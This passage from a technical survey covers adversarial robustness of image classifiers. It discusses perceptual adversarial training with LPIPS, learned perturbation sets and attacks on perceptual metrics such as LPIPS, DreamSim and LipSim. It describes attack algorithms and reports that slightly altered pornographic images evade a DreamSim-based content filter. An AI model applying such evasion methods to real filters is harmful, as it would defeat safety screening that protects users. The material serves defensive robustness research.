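| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adding the relabelled digits afterwards undid much of the robustness to ordinary attacks. Training on both at once worked better, and at one point the network reached 87% and 76%, close to the best result in each column. The final network was still less robust to ordinary attacks than the adversarially trained one, and agreed with people less than the ordinarily trained one. It would be the best of the three if between 43% and 90% of the attacks changed the digit's meaning.

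These figures come from one small network and about 100 altered test images of each kind, and training was unstable, so differences of a few points mean little. The human labels mattered more than the method. When Rauter and colleagues instead used the attack algorithm's labels, which often disagreed with what people saw, further training of the ordinary network reduced its accuracy on clean digits to 7.9%. The remedy therefore needs people to label the altered images, which the pixel norm was supposed to make unnecessary.

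### Natural images

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness at large radii. They expected the same trade-off on other datasets once networks became robust enough, but for ImageNet they give only examples. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an L2 change of 19, while random noise of the same length left the bird clearly recognisable. This shows that the L2 norm is a poor measure of perceptual similarity, but 19 is nearly four times the L2 radius of 5 that Kaufmann and colleagues used for training. Tramèr and colleagues also cite an L∞ change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, which is another ImageNet class.

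*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* doubled the usual training radius on CIFAR-10 from 8/255 to 16/255. At the larger radius, an attack on a robust network could make a frog look partly like a deer, but the training label was still "frog". Accuracy on clean pictures fell with all four training methods, by 5 to 16 percentage points. With two of them, TRADES and a variant of it, models even became less accurate under attacks at 16/255, the radius they were trained on. For TRADES, accuracy under these attacks fell from 19.27% to 10.10%.

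The paper attributes the loss of clean accuracy to the conflicting labels. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, since adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy at radii where hardly any labels change. The experiment did not measure invariance errors, because it scored every answer against the original label. The paper's proposed defence relaxes the target for strongly altered pictures by mixing the network's prediction on the clean picture with its prediction on an even more altered one. Since these predictions replace a human label, the correction works only to the extent that the network already agrees with people.

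The paper treats changes of up to 8/255 as invisible and safe. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* collected human labels that cast doubt on this, because some pictures attacked at this radius no longer fitted their original labels. Bartoldson and colleagues also show one case where the weaker attack used during training made a horse look like a dog, or like something between the two. Training at the usual radius can therefore include some pictures with the wrong label.

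This study cannot settle whether networks make invariance errors on such pictures, because Bartoldson and colleagues asked people only about the 2,629 attacked pictures on which the network had departed from the original label. In roughly 280 of these cases, most people gave the same new label as the network, so the network was right by human labels even though the benchmark counted its answer as a failure. Any invariance errors would be among the 7,371 pictures on which the network kept the original label, and nobody checked those. Removing the 727 pictures that no longer fitted their labels raised the network's measured accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but it is unknown how much such wrong labels affect the trained network.

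### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore and colleagues (March 2026) studied a much larger set of pictures that networks and people classify differently. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% probability. They sample this set by adjusting random noise until the probability passes 90%.

They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

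$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where λ_j is the variance of the samples along the j-th of a set of perpendicular directions. Three directions with equal variance give d = 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation lies along one line.

This measure gives about 3,060 dimensions for a conventional CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for real pictures of one class. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as accuracy under L∞ attacks at 8/255 rose, but the most robust networks still had ratios of about 250. Nearly all the samples looked like noise. A few from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. These came from the classes with the lowest ratios for those networks, from 80 to 307. The vision-language model CLIP had a ratio above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, and it was just as high for a string of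 random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

Salvatore and colleagues argue that volume grows exponentially with dimension, so networks must confidently recognise exponentially many pictures that people would not. They propose this as the origin of adversarial examples. If the set of pictures that a network confidently recognises as cats nearly fills the space of pictures, every picture of a dog is close to some member of it. In line with this, random noise was farther from the set for the more robust networks.

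The measured dimension depends partly on the sampling method, though. A tiny change to a noise image is enough for a conventional network to classify it as a cat, so the samples are almost the same as the noise they started from, and pure noise varies in all 3,072 dimensions. The figure of 3,060 is good evidence that the "cat" set comes close to nearly every noise image, but weaker evidence of the set's own shape.

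The study is only indirectly relevant to invariance errors. An invariance error requires a picture to which people give a new label, and people would give most of these samples no label. The samples also start from noise instead of a real picture, with no limit on how far they can move. The trends are opposite, too, since more robust networks accept a less spread-out set of pictures in Salvatore and colleagues' tests but miss more changes of meaning in Tramèr and colleagues' tests. Both can be true of the same network, because training may remove many noise images from the set that the network labels "3" while extending that set around each real 3, far enough in some directions to include a 5.

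## Training against a learned perceptual distance

A pixel-distance ball large enough to contain a slightly rotated image of a dog also contains images that people would label differently. A distance closer to human vision might avoid this. LPIPS is a natural candidate, since average LPIPS distances matched what people noticed better than L2 did. Laidlaw and colleagues used it to define the perturbation set for adversarial training. Their networks resisted unfamiliar attacks much better than norm-trained networks, but attacks that searched the LPIPS ball still fooled them almost every time.

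### How LPIPS compares two pictures

Each layer of a convolutional network computes a list of numbers, called activations, at every position in a grid over the picture. Each number in the list comes from a different channel, which responds to some pattern, such as an edge or a texture. LPIPS passes both pictures through the same network and compares their activations instead of their pixels.

Write g_l(x) for the activations of picture x in layer l, whose grid measures w_l by h_l. The calculation rescales the list at each position to a Euclidean length of 1, which gives ĝ_l(x). It then divides by the square root of the number of positions, so that layers with large grids do not dominate, and joins the layers into one long vector:

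$$\phi(x)=\left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\dots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right),\qquad d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2.$$

Suppose a single layer has a 2-by-2 grid and two channels, and the activations at one position change from (3, 4) to (4, 3). After rescaling, these are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), with a squared difference of 0.08. Dividing by the four positions gives 0.02, and the distance is the square root of this, about 0.14. A change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) would give a distance of 0, because rescaling removes the overall strength of the response.

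Laidlaw and colleagues mostly used five layers of AlexNet. Activations in these layers are never negative, so the largest possible distance is √10, or about 3.2. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the weights that the original LPIPS fits to human judgements of similarity, since LPIPS works well without them. Their version therefore uses no direct data about what looks similar to people, only what AlexNet learned from labelled photographs. Distances also depend on the network, and AlexNet's are about twice as large as ResNet-50's.

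### The training objective and its adversary

Perceptual adversarial training keeps Mądry and colleagues' objective and replaces the pixel ball with an LPIPS ball:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{d(x',x)\le\varepsilon}\ell\big((x',y),w\big)\Big].$$

Training against LPIPS is therefore also a form of DRO, with an ambiguity set generated by LPIPS balls. The altered image keeps its original label.

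The inner maximisation is harder than with a pixel ball. An attack can return to an L∞ ball by clipping each pixel value, but no such formula exists for LPIPS. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) gets round this by charging for any distance beyond ε. It looks for the picture x′ that maximises

$$m(x',y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x',x)-\varepsilon\big),$$

where m is the lead of the highest-scoring wrong class over the right one and λ is the price. Sinha and colleagues' adversary pays for every move, whereas this one moves free of charge up to ε. The attack has four steps.

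1. Add a little random noise to the picture and set λ to 0.01.
2. Follow the gradient of the penalised objective, scaling each step to cover a chosen LPIPS distance. This distance shrinks from ε to ε/10 during the run.
3. Make five such runs, multiplying λ by 10 whenever a run ends outside the ball.
4. If the picture is still outside, move it back with an approximate method.

Training uses Fast-LPA, which needs less computation because it makes a single run while λ rises from 1 to 10 and skips step 4. Training took about 12 hours on one GPU for CIFAR-10 and five days on four GPUs for ImageNet-100.

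Fast-LPA skips step 4, so it can leave the ball, and much of its benefit seems to depend on this. One CIFAR-10 network trained at a nominal radius of 0.5 had a union accuracy of 21.9%. When Laidlaw and colleagues moved the training pictures back into the ball, this fell to 5.8%. Training at 0.4 without moving them back gave a similar 4.9%, so a fairly small difference in radius had a large effect. They concluded that skipping the step enlarges the effective radius, which means the network's real perturbation set was larger than the stated one.

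To save time and protect clean accuracy, training attacks only the pictures the network already classifies correctly. Attacking every picture raised union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 21.9% to 26.8%, but lowered clean accuracy from 82.4% to 74.5%.

The network that measures the distance can be a separate one with fixed parameters, such as AlexNet, or the classifier being trained. If it is the classifier, the measure changes as training proceeds and may reinforce the classifier's blind spots. If a network produces the same activations for a 3 and an altered version that people read as a 5, the distance between them is zero, and the classifier is then trained to give both the same label. Laidlaw and colleagues did not report a test for such invariance errors.

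### Results on attacks outside the training set

The table shows the accuracy of the perceptually trained networks, in per cent. Union accuracy covers the pixel-norm, JPEG, spatial and recolouring attacks, but not LPA. The CIFAR-10 tests had no JPEG attack.

| Dataset and measuring network | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, classifier itself | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
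| ImageNet-100, AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, classifier itself | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | – | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | – | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

The best networks trained with a learned perceptual distance reached a union accuracy of 32.5% over five attacks on ImageNet-100 and 27.8% over four attacks on CIFAR-10, without training on any of those attacks. The best networks trained against norm-bounded attacks reached 12.3% on ImageNet-100 and 4.6% on CIFAR-10.

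Training against a learned perceptual distance considerably reduces accuracy on clean pictures, and it protects less well against L∞ attacks than L∞ training does. On ImageNet-100, the network with the best union accuracy classified 72.6% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary network. Under L∞ attacks, it was 45.0% accurate, compared with 55.7% for a network trained with L∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding L∞ figures were 28.7% and 49.0%.

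But on ImageNet-100, the network trained with AlexNet's distances matched the L2-trained network's 41.0% accuracy under L2 attacks and was about as accurate on clean pictures (75.7% against 75.3%), while its union accuracy was twice as high. Most of its advantage came from recolouring and from the spatial attack, where it scored 39.0% against 22.8%.

Perceptual training also did as well as training on a list of attacks. The "max" strategy, which trained on all four CIFAR-10 attacks, reached a union accuracy of 21.4%, while the network that measured its own distances reached 21.9% in a quarter of the training time. That network also beat dedicated training against recolouring, by 71.0% to 65.0%. This was probably because it was trained on larger changes, since dedicated training at twice the usual strength reached 81.2%.

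The choice of radius complicates the claim that the attacks were unforeseen. On CIFAR-10, the test pictures were on average 1.13 from their originals by AlexNet's measure and 0.88 by the classifier's own. Laidlaw and colleagues trained at a radius of 1 with AlexNet's measure and 0.5 with the classifier's, and say they chose the smaller radius because of this difference. The AlexNet radius is close to the average distance of the test attacks, which may explain why AlexNet's distances gave the better result. When they reduced the AlexNet radius to 0.7, union accuracy fell from 27.8% to 16.7%. A defender who did not know how far away the attacks would be might choose a worse radius.

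A learned distance may not be the only way to get this kind of transfer. Manifold regularisation, a defence that trains without attacks, had 21.2% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 9.1% accuracy under LPA. Its clean accuracy was 72.1%, about the same as for the network trained with AlexNet's distances.

Laidlaw and colleagues also measured how much random corruptions such as blur and fog raised a network's error, as a fraction of the rise for AlexNet. On ImageNet-100 the fraction was 0.37 for the best perceptually trained network and 0.41 for the L2 network. The gain is small, and part of it may arise because a network with lower clean accuracy has less accuracy to lose.

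### Why one radius covers several kinds of change

Laidlaw and colleagues measured the distances between ImageNet-100 pictures and versions altered by the five attacks. The pixel distances differed enormously between types of attack, but the LPIPS distances were similar.

Suppose faint noise moves a picture by 1 in L2 and 0.9 in LPIPS, while a slight warp moves it by 6 in L2 and 1.0 in LPIPS. An L2 ball of radius 6 contains both changes, but it also allows noise six times as strong, which may hide what the picture shows. An LPIPS ball of radius 1.0 contains both changes and leaves room for only slightly stronger noise.

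The network's structure probably explains much of this. When an edge moves by a pixel, many pixel values change, but a channel that responds to edges still responds at nearly the same position. In deeper layers each position covers a larger part of the picture, so a small shift matters even less. Adversarial noise, by contrast, changes each pixel very little but disturbs many activations.

Laidlaw and colleagues also found that nearly every picture vulnerable to an L2 or spatial attack was vulnerable to LPA, whereas the L2 and spatial attacks overlapped only partly with each other. They take this as evidence that the perceptual set contains the L2 and spatial sets. The evidence is weak, because an attack that fools a network on almost every picture will overlap with any other attack.

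### Stronger attacks within the LPIPS ball

The LPA column of the table shows that the networks gained little robustness to the full set of perturbations they were meant to withstand. At an LPIPS radius of 0.5, measured by AlexNet, accuracy was at most 2.4% on ImageNet-100 and 9.8% on CIFAR-10.

The result depends heavily on which network measures the distance. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked one perceptually trained ImageNet-100 network, limiting the change by the distance between the network's own activations. They set the limit to 0.25 because AlexNet's distances are about twice as large. The network kept at least 39.6% accuracy under these attacks, but only 2.4% under the strongest attack limited by AlexNet's distance. It seems to have become robust to changes that are small by its own measure, but AlexNet's measure also allows other changes.

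Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022) attacked the released ImageNet-100 network trained with AlexNet's distances, using a general-purpose solver that can handle functions with kinks (*Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*). Most attacks stop after a fixed number of steps, but this solver can also stop when the image is within the distance limit and small changes no longer improve the attack's objective. The next table gives results at the same radius of 0.5, with the margin between classes as the objective.

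| Attack | Fooled the network within the limit | Ended outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) | 38.5% | 0% |
| Fast-LPA | 56.8% | 41.6% |
| LPA | 97.0% | 0% |
| Liang and colleagues' solver | 100% | 0% |

The network thus had no measurable robustness at its nominal training radius. When Fast-LPA used cross-entropy, the same loss as training, 73.8% of the pictures it produced were outside the limit. This test used the finished network, but the result is consistent with the finding that the training pictures often left the ball.

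A longer paper on the same solver, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), looked for the smallest LPIPS change that would fool this network on each of 85 pictures. All the changes it found were much smaller than 0.5, and the paper concludes that Laidlaw and colleagues' radius was unreasonably large.

Accuracy under pixel-norm attacks fell much less. Combining the new solver with AutoAttack's gradient attack left 40.5% accuracy under L2 and 45.1% under L∞, close to the 41.0% and 46.8% that Laidlaw and colleagues reported. The tests did not include stronger warps or recolouring, where perceptual training had its clearest advantage over L2 training, so it is unclear how much of the gain in union accuracy would survive them.

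The two findings are compatible. A spatial attack can only warp a picture, and an L2 attack can only make changes with a small L2 norm. An attack within the LPIPS ball can combine warps, colour changes and noise in any way that barely changes AlexNet's activations. Fast-LPA apparently produced pictures varied enough to protect against the narrower attacks, without finding the worst pictures in the ball. In DRO terms, training improved the network on some distributions in or near the stated ambiguity set, but did not achieve a low maximum loss over that set.

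### SSIM and PieAPP as transport costs

*Human Imperceptible Attacks and Applications to Improve Fairness* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses perceptual measures in Wasserstein DRO. It keeps Sinha and colleagues' duality result and the infinite cost of changing a label, but replaces the squared Euclidean cost of altering a picture with either 1 − SSIM or PieAPP. PieAPP is a neural network trained to predict which of two distorted pictures people would judge closer to a reference picture.

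For SSIM they derived a one-step attack. It moves the picture in the direction

$$\Delta=H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\ell,$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the cost at the original picture. Dividing by the curvature steers the attack away from changes that the cost makes expensive. With the earlier cost 100x² + y² and a loss gradient of (1, 1), H has 200 and 2 on its diagonal, so Δ is (0.005, 0.5). This is the same direction as the best move found earlier, almost entirely along the second coordinate.

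On a few MNIST digits, this attack fooled a network without changing the digit's shape, whereas L2 attacks of the same length made digits look like the class the network predicted. Hua and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. H has about 615,000 entries for an MNIST digit, but about 72 billion for the colour photographs in their main experiments.

For those photographs, the attack uses PieAPP and takes ordinary gradient steps on the loss minus the cost. It stops as soon as the network's answer is wrong by a chosen margin. Stopping there keeps the changes small, but the attack is not designed to reach the maximum in the surrogate loss, so the duality result does not exactly describe what the algorithm computes.

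Hua and colleagues compared attacks on 1,000 pictures. With the margin at zero, the PieAPP attack fooled the network every time, at an average LPIPS distance of 0.0073. This version of LPIPS has a different scale from Laidlaw and colleagues'. LPA's average was 0.052, but LPA does not stop early and can use all the distance it is allowed. An L2 attack that also stopped early averaged 0.0078, so using PieAPP instead of L2 made little difference. Hua and colleagues judged the pictures with other automatic measures because asking people about every pair would have been expensive.

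They then built a set of attacked photographs and trained 50 networks on it. Their average clean accuracy was 84.3%, compared with 79.7% for networks trained on L2 attacks and 87.5% for the original network. In the main test, which concerned fairness, the original network was more accurate on photographs from richer countries. Training on PieAPP attacks weakened this link more than training on L2 attacks did. In the published version, Hua, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that it also weakened the link more than training on attacks limited by a perceptual colour distance. All 50 networks were trained on the same attacked dataset, so the statistical tests reflect only the randomness of training.

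Neither version reports how the trained networks perform under attack. The work shows that a neural network can serve as the transport cost and that the training can be carried out, but not whether the training makes a classifier more robust.

### What a neural cost changes in the theory

The duality result can still hold when the transport cost is LPIPS, PieAPP or SSIM, but the surrogate loss is harder to compute. *NCVX* (2022) notes that in an LPIPS attack on a network with rectified linear units, the loss and the distance limit are both non-convex and not differentiable everywhere.

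Near the original picture, squared LPIPS is roughly ‖Jδ‖², where δ is the change and J is the matrix of derivatives of φ. For the squared Euclidean cost, a penalty above L/2 was enough to rule out false peaks. If one unit of change in some direction moves φ by only 0.01, squared LPIPS curves 10,000 times less in that direction than the squared Euclidean cost, and the penalty has to exceed 5,000L. If changes in some direction have no effect on the activations, no finite penalty is enough.

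If false peaks remain, an attack may underestimate the surrogate loss, and the certificate no longer holds. The gap between PPGD and Liang and colleagues' solver suggests this error can be large.

Limiting only the average change is also riskier here. Since AlexNet's LPIPS distance cannot exceed about 3.2, an adversary with an average budget of 0.5 can replace at least 16% of the pictures with arbitrary ones and keep the old labels, compared with 3.1% for L∞ at 8/255. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this by limiting the change to each picture separately.

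Słowik and Bottou's theorem assumes that the ambiguity set stays fixed while the parameters vary. This holds when a fixed AlexNet computes the distance. When the classifier being trained computes the distance, every parameter update also changes the set, and the theorem does not establish where such training ends.

### Perturbation sets learned from examples

LPIPS measures how far a picture has changed. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, instead trained a network to produce the changes. Their method needs pairs of pictures, each with an original and an altered version, such as the same scene under two lights. A conditional variational autoencoder learns to summarise each alteration in a short list of numbers z, and a generator g rebuilds the altered picture from the original and z. The perturbation set is then

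$$S(x)=\{\,g(z,x):\|z\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

This makes the adversary's task easier than with LPIPS, because the adversary searches over z inside a Euclidean ball, where projection is simple. The generator then turns each z into an image.

Wong and Kolter proved that an autoencoder trained well enough gives a set that contains a close approximation of each real alteration. This result concerns what Sharif and colleagues call the necessary condition, which a set of all possible pictures would also meet. No theorem covers the sufficient condition, that the label is still correct for every picture in the set.

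In their largest classification experiment, they trained on 12 kinds of severe blur, weather and digital corruption on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The new corruptions are three kinds absent from training. The two radii are the median and the 75th percentile of the values of z for real corruptions.

| Training | Clean | New corruptions | Attack at radius 3.9 | Attack at radius 10.2 |
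|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| L∞ adversarial training | 89.7 | 80.3 | 50.7 | 23.6 |
| On the real corrupted pictures | 90.6 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| On random samples from the learned set | 94.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Adversarial training on the learned set | 94.6 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

Clean accuracy hardly fell, unlike in perceptual adversarial training, and the gain on new corruptions is encouraging. The last two columns are weaker evidence because the attacks used the same generator as the training, so they don't test an adversary who finds a real blur or fog that the generator cannot produce. In a second experiment, on identifying materials under different lighting, adversarial training raised accuracy at the largest radius from 27.1% to 35.4%. On the real test photographs, its accuracy was 41.7%, compared with 45.2% for training on the original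 data.

Learning from pairs still requires human judgement during data collection, because someone has to choose pairs that show the same thing. The learned set covers little beyond the kinds of change in those pairs, so the method is better suited to a camera with known lighting problems than to defending against an adversary who can make other kinds of change.

Muthukumar and colleagues need no pairs, because their limit uses the directions from a picture to training pictures of other classes. Unlike LPIPS and DreamSim balls, their set is convex, because it is defined by linear inequalities, so an attack can project onto it exactly. The researchers did not train networks on the set, but they tested existing robust ImageNet networks against changes that had to satisfy both this limit and an L∞ limit of 16/255. The best network's accuracy rose from 25% under the L∞ limit alone to 32% under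 both, and another network's rose from 4% to 17%. Some rise is inevitable when the set shrinks. The attacks also searched the L∞ ball first and then moved the result into the smaller set, so an attack designed for that set would probably lower the accuracies under both limits.

Other work improves the distance itself. *R-LPIPS* (2023) trains LPIPS on adversarial pictures and substitutes it for ordinary LPIPS in Laidlaw and colleagues' two attacks. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) builds distances from robust versions of CLIP, a much larger model than AlexNet, and reports that they rival DreamSim at predicting human judgements and resist attacks better. A classifier could train against either distance, but a better distance would not by itself fix the weak training adversary that Liang and colleagues' results exposed. It is also uncertain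 how well such training scales, since Laidlaw and colleagues' largest experiment covered only 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

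## Tests of whether perceptual metrics are themselves reliable

Perceptual metrics are supposed to help defend neural networks against adversarial examples. But LPIPS and most newer metrics use neural networks to compute distances, so adversarial examples may fool them too. Perceptual training, which relies on these metrics to make a network robust, is therefore partly circular. Researchers have attacked the main metrics directly and tried several ways of making them more robust.

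### False similarity and false difference

*E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) sets two conditions for a metric that matches human vision. The distance should be large when people see two pictures as very different, and small when they see them as similar. Breaking the first condition produces a false similarity, and breaking the second a false difference.

If a metric wrongly rates a changed image as similar to the original, the perturbation set includes an image that does not belong there, which can lead to invariance errors. If it wrongly rates a harmless change as large, the set leaves that change out, which can lead to sensitivity errors. In Wasserstein DRO, the transport cost is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

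The adversary used in training searches for images with high loss, so it tends to find false similarities, where the metric rates an image as close to the original even though the original label no longer fits. False differences are images that look similar to the original but that the metric places outside the ball. Training never covers them, but a real attacker can use them later.

### Attacks on LPIPS and SSIM

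Kettunen and colleagues searched for both kinds of error on 30 photographs. To find false similarities, they added faint noise to each photograph and measured the noisy copy's LPIPS distance from the original. They then changed the original as far as they could towards an unrelated photograph without exceeding that distance. When LPIPS used the VGG network, the altered images were on average 16 times as far from the originals in L2 as the noisy copies were, and the published examples look very different from the originals.

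To find false differences, they looked for the largest LPIPS distance that a change no larger than the faint noise could produce. With VGG, this distance averaged 3.1 times the distance between two different photographs in the dataset. They did not ask people to judge the pictures. In the second test, they used a small L2 distance as a substitute for human judgements of similarity, which is reasonable for changes as small as faint noise.

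Both errors occur because LPIPS is far more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. Kettunen and colleagues estimated that the curvature of the squared distance is about 112 million times as large in the most sensitive direction as in the least sensitive one. For small changes, an attacker can therefore move a picture about 10,000 times as far in the least sensitive direction as in the most sensitive one for the same LPIPS distance.

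Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested more metrics against human votes. From sets of three pictures, a reference and two distorted versions, they kept the 12,227 in which all five voters had picked the same version as closer to the reference. They then altered that version to make the metric rank it as less similar. One attack changed many pixels by up to about 4/255, and another changed a single pixel. The last two columns of the table give the share of initially correct rankings that each attack reversed. DISTS is a newer network-based metric that compares structure and texture.

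| Metric | Agreed with people before the attack | Reversed by small changes to many pixels | Reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS matched human judgements more often than L2 did, but it was much easier to attack. DISTS shows that a metric can be accurate and fairly robust to small changes across many pixels, although changing one pixel reversed two thirds of its rankings. Ghildyal and Liu also reversed the attack, altering the less similar version until LPIPS with AlexNet ranked it as more similar. This succeeded for 59.9% of the correct rankings, so LPIPS can be made to understate perceptual distance as well as overstate it.

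These percentages depend on how different the two versions were to begin with. For LPIPS with AlexNet, the attack on many pixels reversed 73% of the rankings on one additional dataset and nearly all of them on another. A reversed ranking is also a poor measure of the size of the error, since a distance may only have to rise from 0.30 to 0.31 to exceed the other. For perturbation sets, Kettunen and colleagues' results are more worrying, because they show very large errors in the distance itself.

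None of this contradicts the correlation of 0.94 that Laidlaw and colleagues found between average LPIPS distances and what people noticed. Their study used attacks designed to fool a classifier, not to make the LPIPS distance misleading.

### Attacks on DreamSim

DreamSim compares pictures using three large networks, fine-tuned on NIGHTS, a dataset of human choices about which of two variations looks more like a reference picture. It matches the human choice 96.2% of the time on this dataset. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) altered only the reference picture. An L2 change of 0.5 reduced agreement to 46.3%, and a change of 2 reduced it to 0.9%. If the pictures were 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 0.5 is the same size as changing every colour value by a third of one brightness level.

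They also attacked DreamSim's features directly on 500 ImageNet pictures. An L2 change of 1 raised the average distance between a picture and its altered copy from 0 to about 0.6, a distance that DreamSim otherwise gives to pictures of different things.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* reports the opposite error in a test of content filters. The filter compares a new picture with 1,500 labelled ones and copies the label of the nearest. Using DreamSim to measure distance, it recognised 95.6% of pornographic pictures. The attacker then changed these pictures by up to 8/255 to bring them closer to 16 harmless pictures, without knowing which pictures the filter used. The filter recognised only 5.4% of the altered pictures and matched 84% to a harmless one. A DreamSim ball around a harmless photograph can therefore contain a slightly altered pornographic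 one, which adversarial training would label as harmless.

### Averaging over transformed copies

Kettunen and colleagues' fix, E-LPIPS, applies the same random transformation to both images before comparing them, and averages the LPIPS distance over many such transformations. These include shifting, flipping, shrinking and dimming the images, and swapping their colour channels. A change that LPIPS misses in the original images may show up once both are shifted by three pixels, so an attacker has to find a change that LPIPS misses under nearly all the transformations.

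They repeated both attacks with full knowledge of the defence. In the search for false similarities, the pictures moved 3 times as far as the noisy copy, down from 16 times. In the search for false differences, the score reached 0.63 times the distance between different photographs, down from 3.1 times. This is a large improvement, but a change as small as faint noise can still score almost two thirds as much as a different photograph.

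E-LPIPS, the repaired version of LPIPS, agrees with people about as well as the original. On a standard test that scores a metric by the share of voters who made the same choice, E-LPIPS scored 69.2%. Ordinary LPIPS scored between 68.7% and 70.1%, depending on its network, and L2 scored 63%. People score only 73.9%, because they often disagree with one another.

Ghildyal and Liu tested E-LPIPS on 2,726 pictures that they had slightly warped to fool LPIPS with AlexNet. The warps reversed 21% of E-LPIPS's correct rankings, compared with 6% for LPIPS with VGG. Some of E-LPIPS's reversals may be random, since its distances vary slightly between runs. When they added 20 steps of pixel changes to the warps, the figures were 33% for E-LPIPS and 43% for LPIPS with VGG. E-LPIPS's averaging over transformations seems to protect better against pixel changes than against warps.

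### Training the metric on attacked pictures

LPIPS normally uses people's choices between two distorted pictures to learn how much weight to give each channel of its network. R-LPIPS learns these weights by adversarial training. At each step, an attack alters one of the two pictures within an L∞ or L2 ball, and training adjusts the weights so that the metric still predicts which picture people chose.

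*R-LPIPS* reports modest gains in agreement with human judgements under attack. When an attack changed one picture by up to 8/255, ordinary LPIPS's agreement, averaged over six kinds of distortion, fell from 69.8% to 59.9%. Agreement for the version trained in an L∞ ball fell from 69.2% to 62.4%. Reweighting channels probably has limited benefit if most of them are vulnerable.

A second experiment tested for false differences in ImageNet-100 pictures. After L∞ changes of up to 0.05, nearly all the pictures had LPIPS distances above 0.5 from their originals, but very small R-LPIPS distances. The paper calls such changes nearly imperceptible, which is doubtful because 0.05 is almost 13/255, and participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study often noticed changes of only 8/255. R-LPIPS may therefore understate the differences people see.

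The paper also tested Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks against LPA, using R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS to limit the change. With a limit of 0.5, the better network's accuracy was 9.8% under LPIPS and 0.2% under R-LPIPS. But R-LPIPS gave much lower distances than LPIPS to the altered ImageNet pictures, so the same limit probably allows a larger set of changes. The networks do not resist these changes, but people might notice them.

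### A proven bound on the distance

Ghazanfari and colleagues built LipSim from a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output never moves further than its input. If f(x) is the network's output for picture x, scaled to length 1, then

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2,\qquad d(x,x')=1-\langle f(x),f(x')\rangle.$$

Altering x by δ changes its distance to any other picture x′ by at most ‖δ‖₂. The change is the inner product of f(x + δ) − f(x) with f(x′), and f(x′) has length 1. DreamSim's networks do not have this property, so Ghazanfari and colleagues trained a new network to imitate DreamSim's output, then fine-tuned it on the human choices in NIGHTS.

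The bound also certifies individual rankings. Suppose two variations are 0.3 and 0.5 from the reference, and their outputs are 0.8 apart. To change the ranking, an attacker must move the reference by more than (0.5 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.25 in L2.

One version of LipSim agreed with people on 82.9% of NIGHTS, compared with 96.2% for DreamSim. It was certifiably correct on 66.4% for L2 changes of up to 36/255 and on 23.5% for changes of up to 108/255. These limits apply to the whole change rather than to each pixel, so in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, even the larger one is equivalent to changing every colour value by less than a third of one brightness level. The certificates therefore cover only changes far smaller than people can notice. Results were better in tests with actual attacks, where another version agreed with people 72.2% of the time under L2 changes of 2, compared with 85.6% without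 an attack.

LipSim's bound ensures that a small pixel change produces only a small distance, but it still allows the metric to assign a small distance to very different pictures. A network that gave every picture the same output would meet the bound, because all distances would be zero. A lower bound on the distance would exclude such a network, but one based on the pixel norm would wrongly force the metric to assign a large distance between a photograph and a copy shifted by one pixel. The evidence that LipSim separates different pictures therefore comes from its agreement with human judgements.

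### Robust versions of CLIP

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* makes the underlying network robust instead of adjusting the weights on its features. One method adversarially trains CLIP's image network to label ImageNet pictures correctly when an attack changes them by up to 4/255. The other trains it to keep its output for an attacked picture close to the original CLIP's output for the clean picture, which requires no labels. Either way, the distance between two pictures depends on the angle between their outputs.

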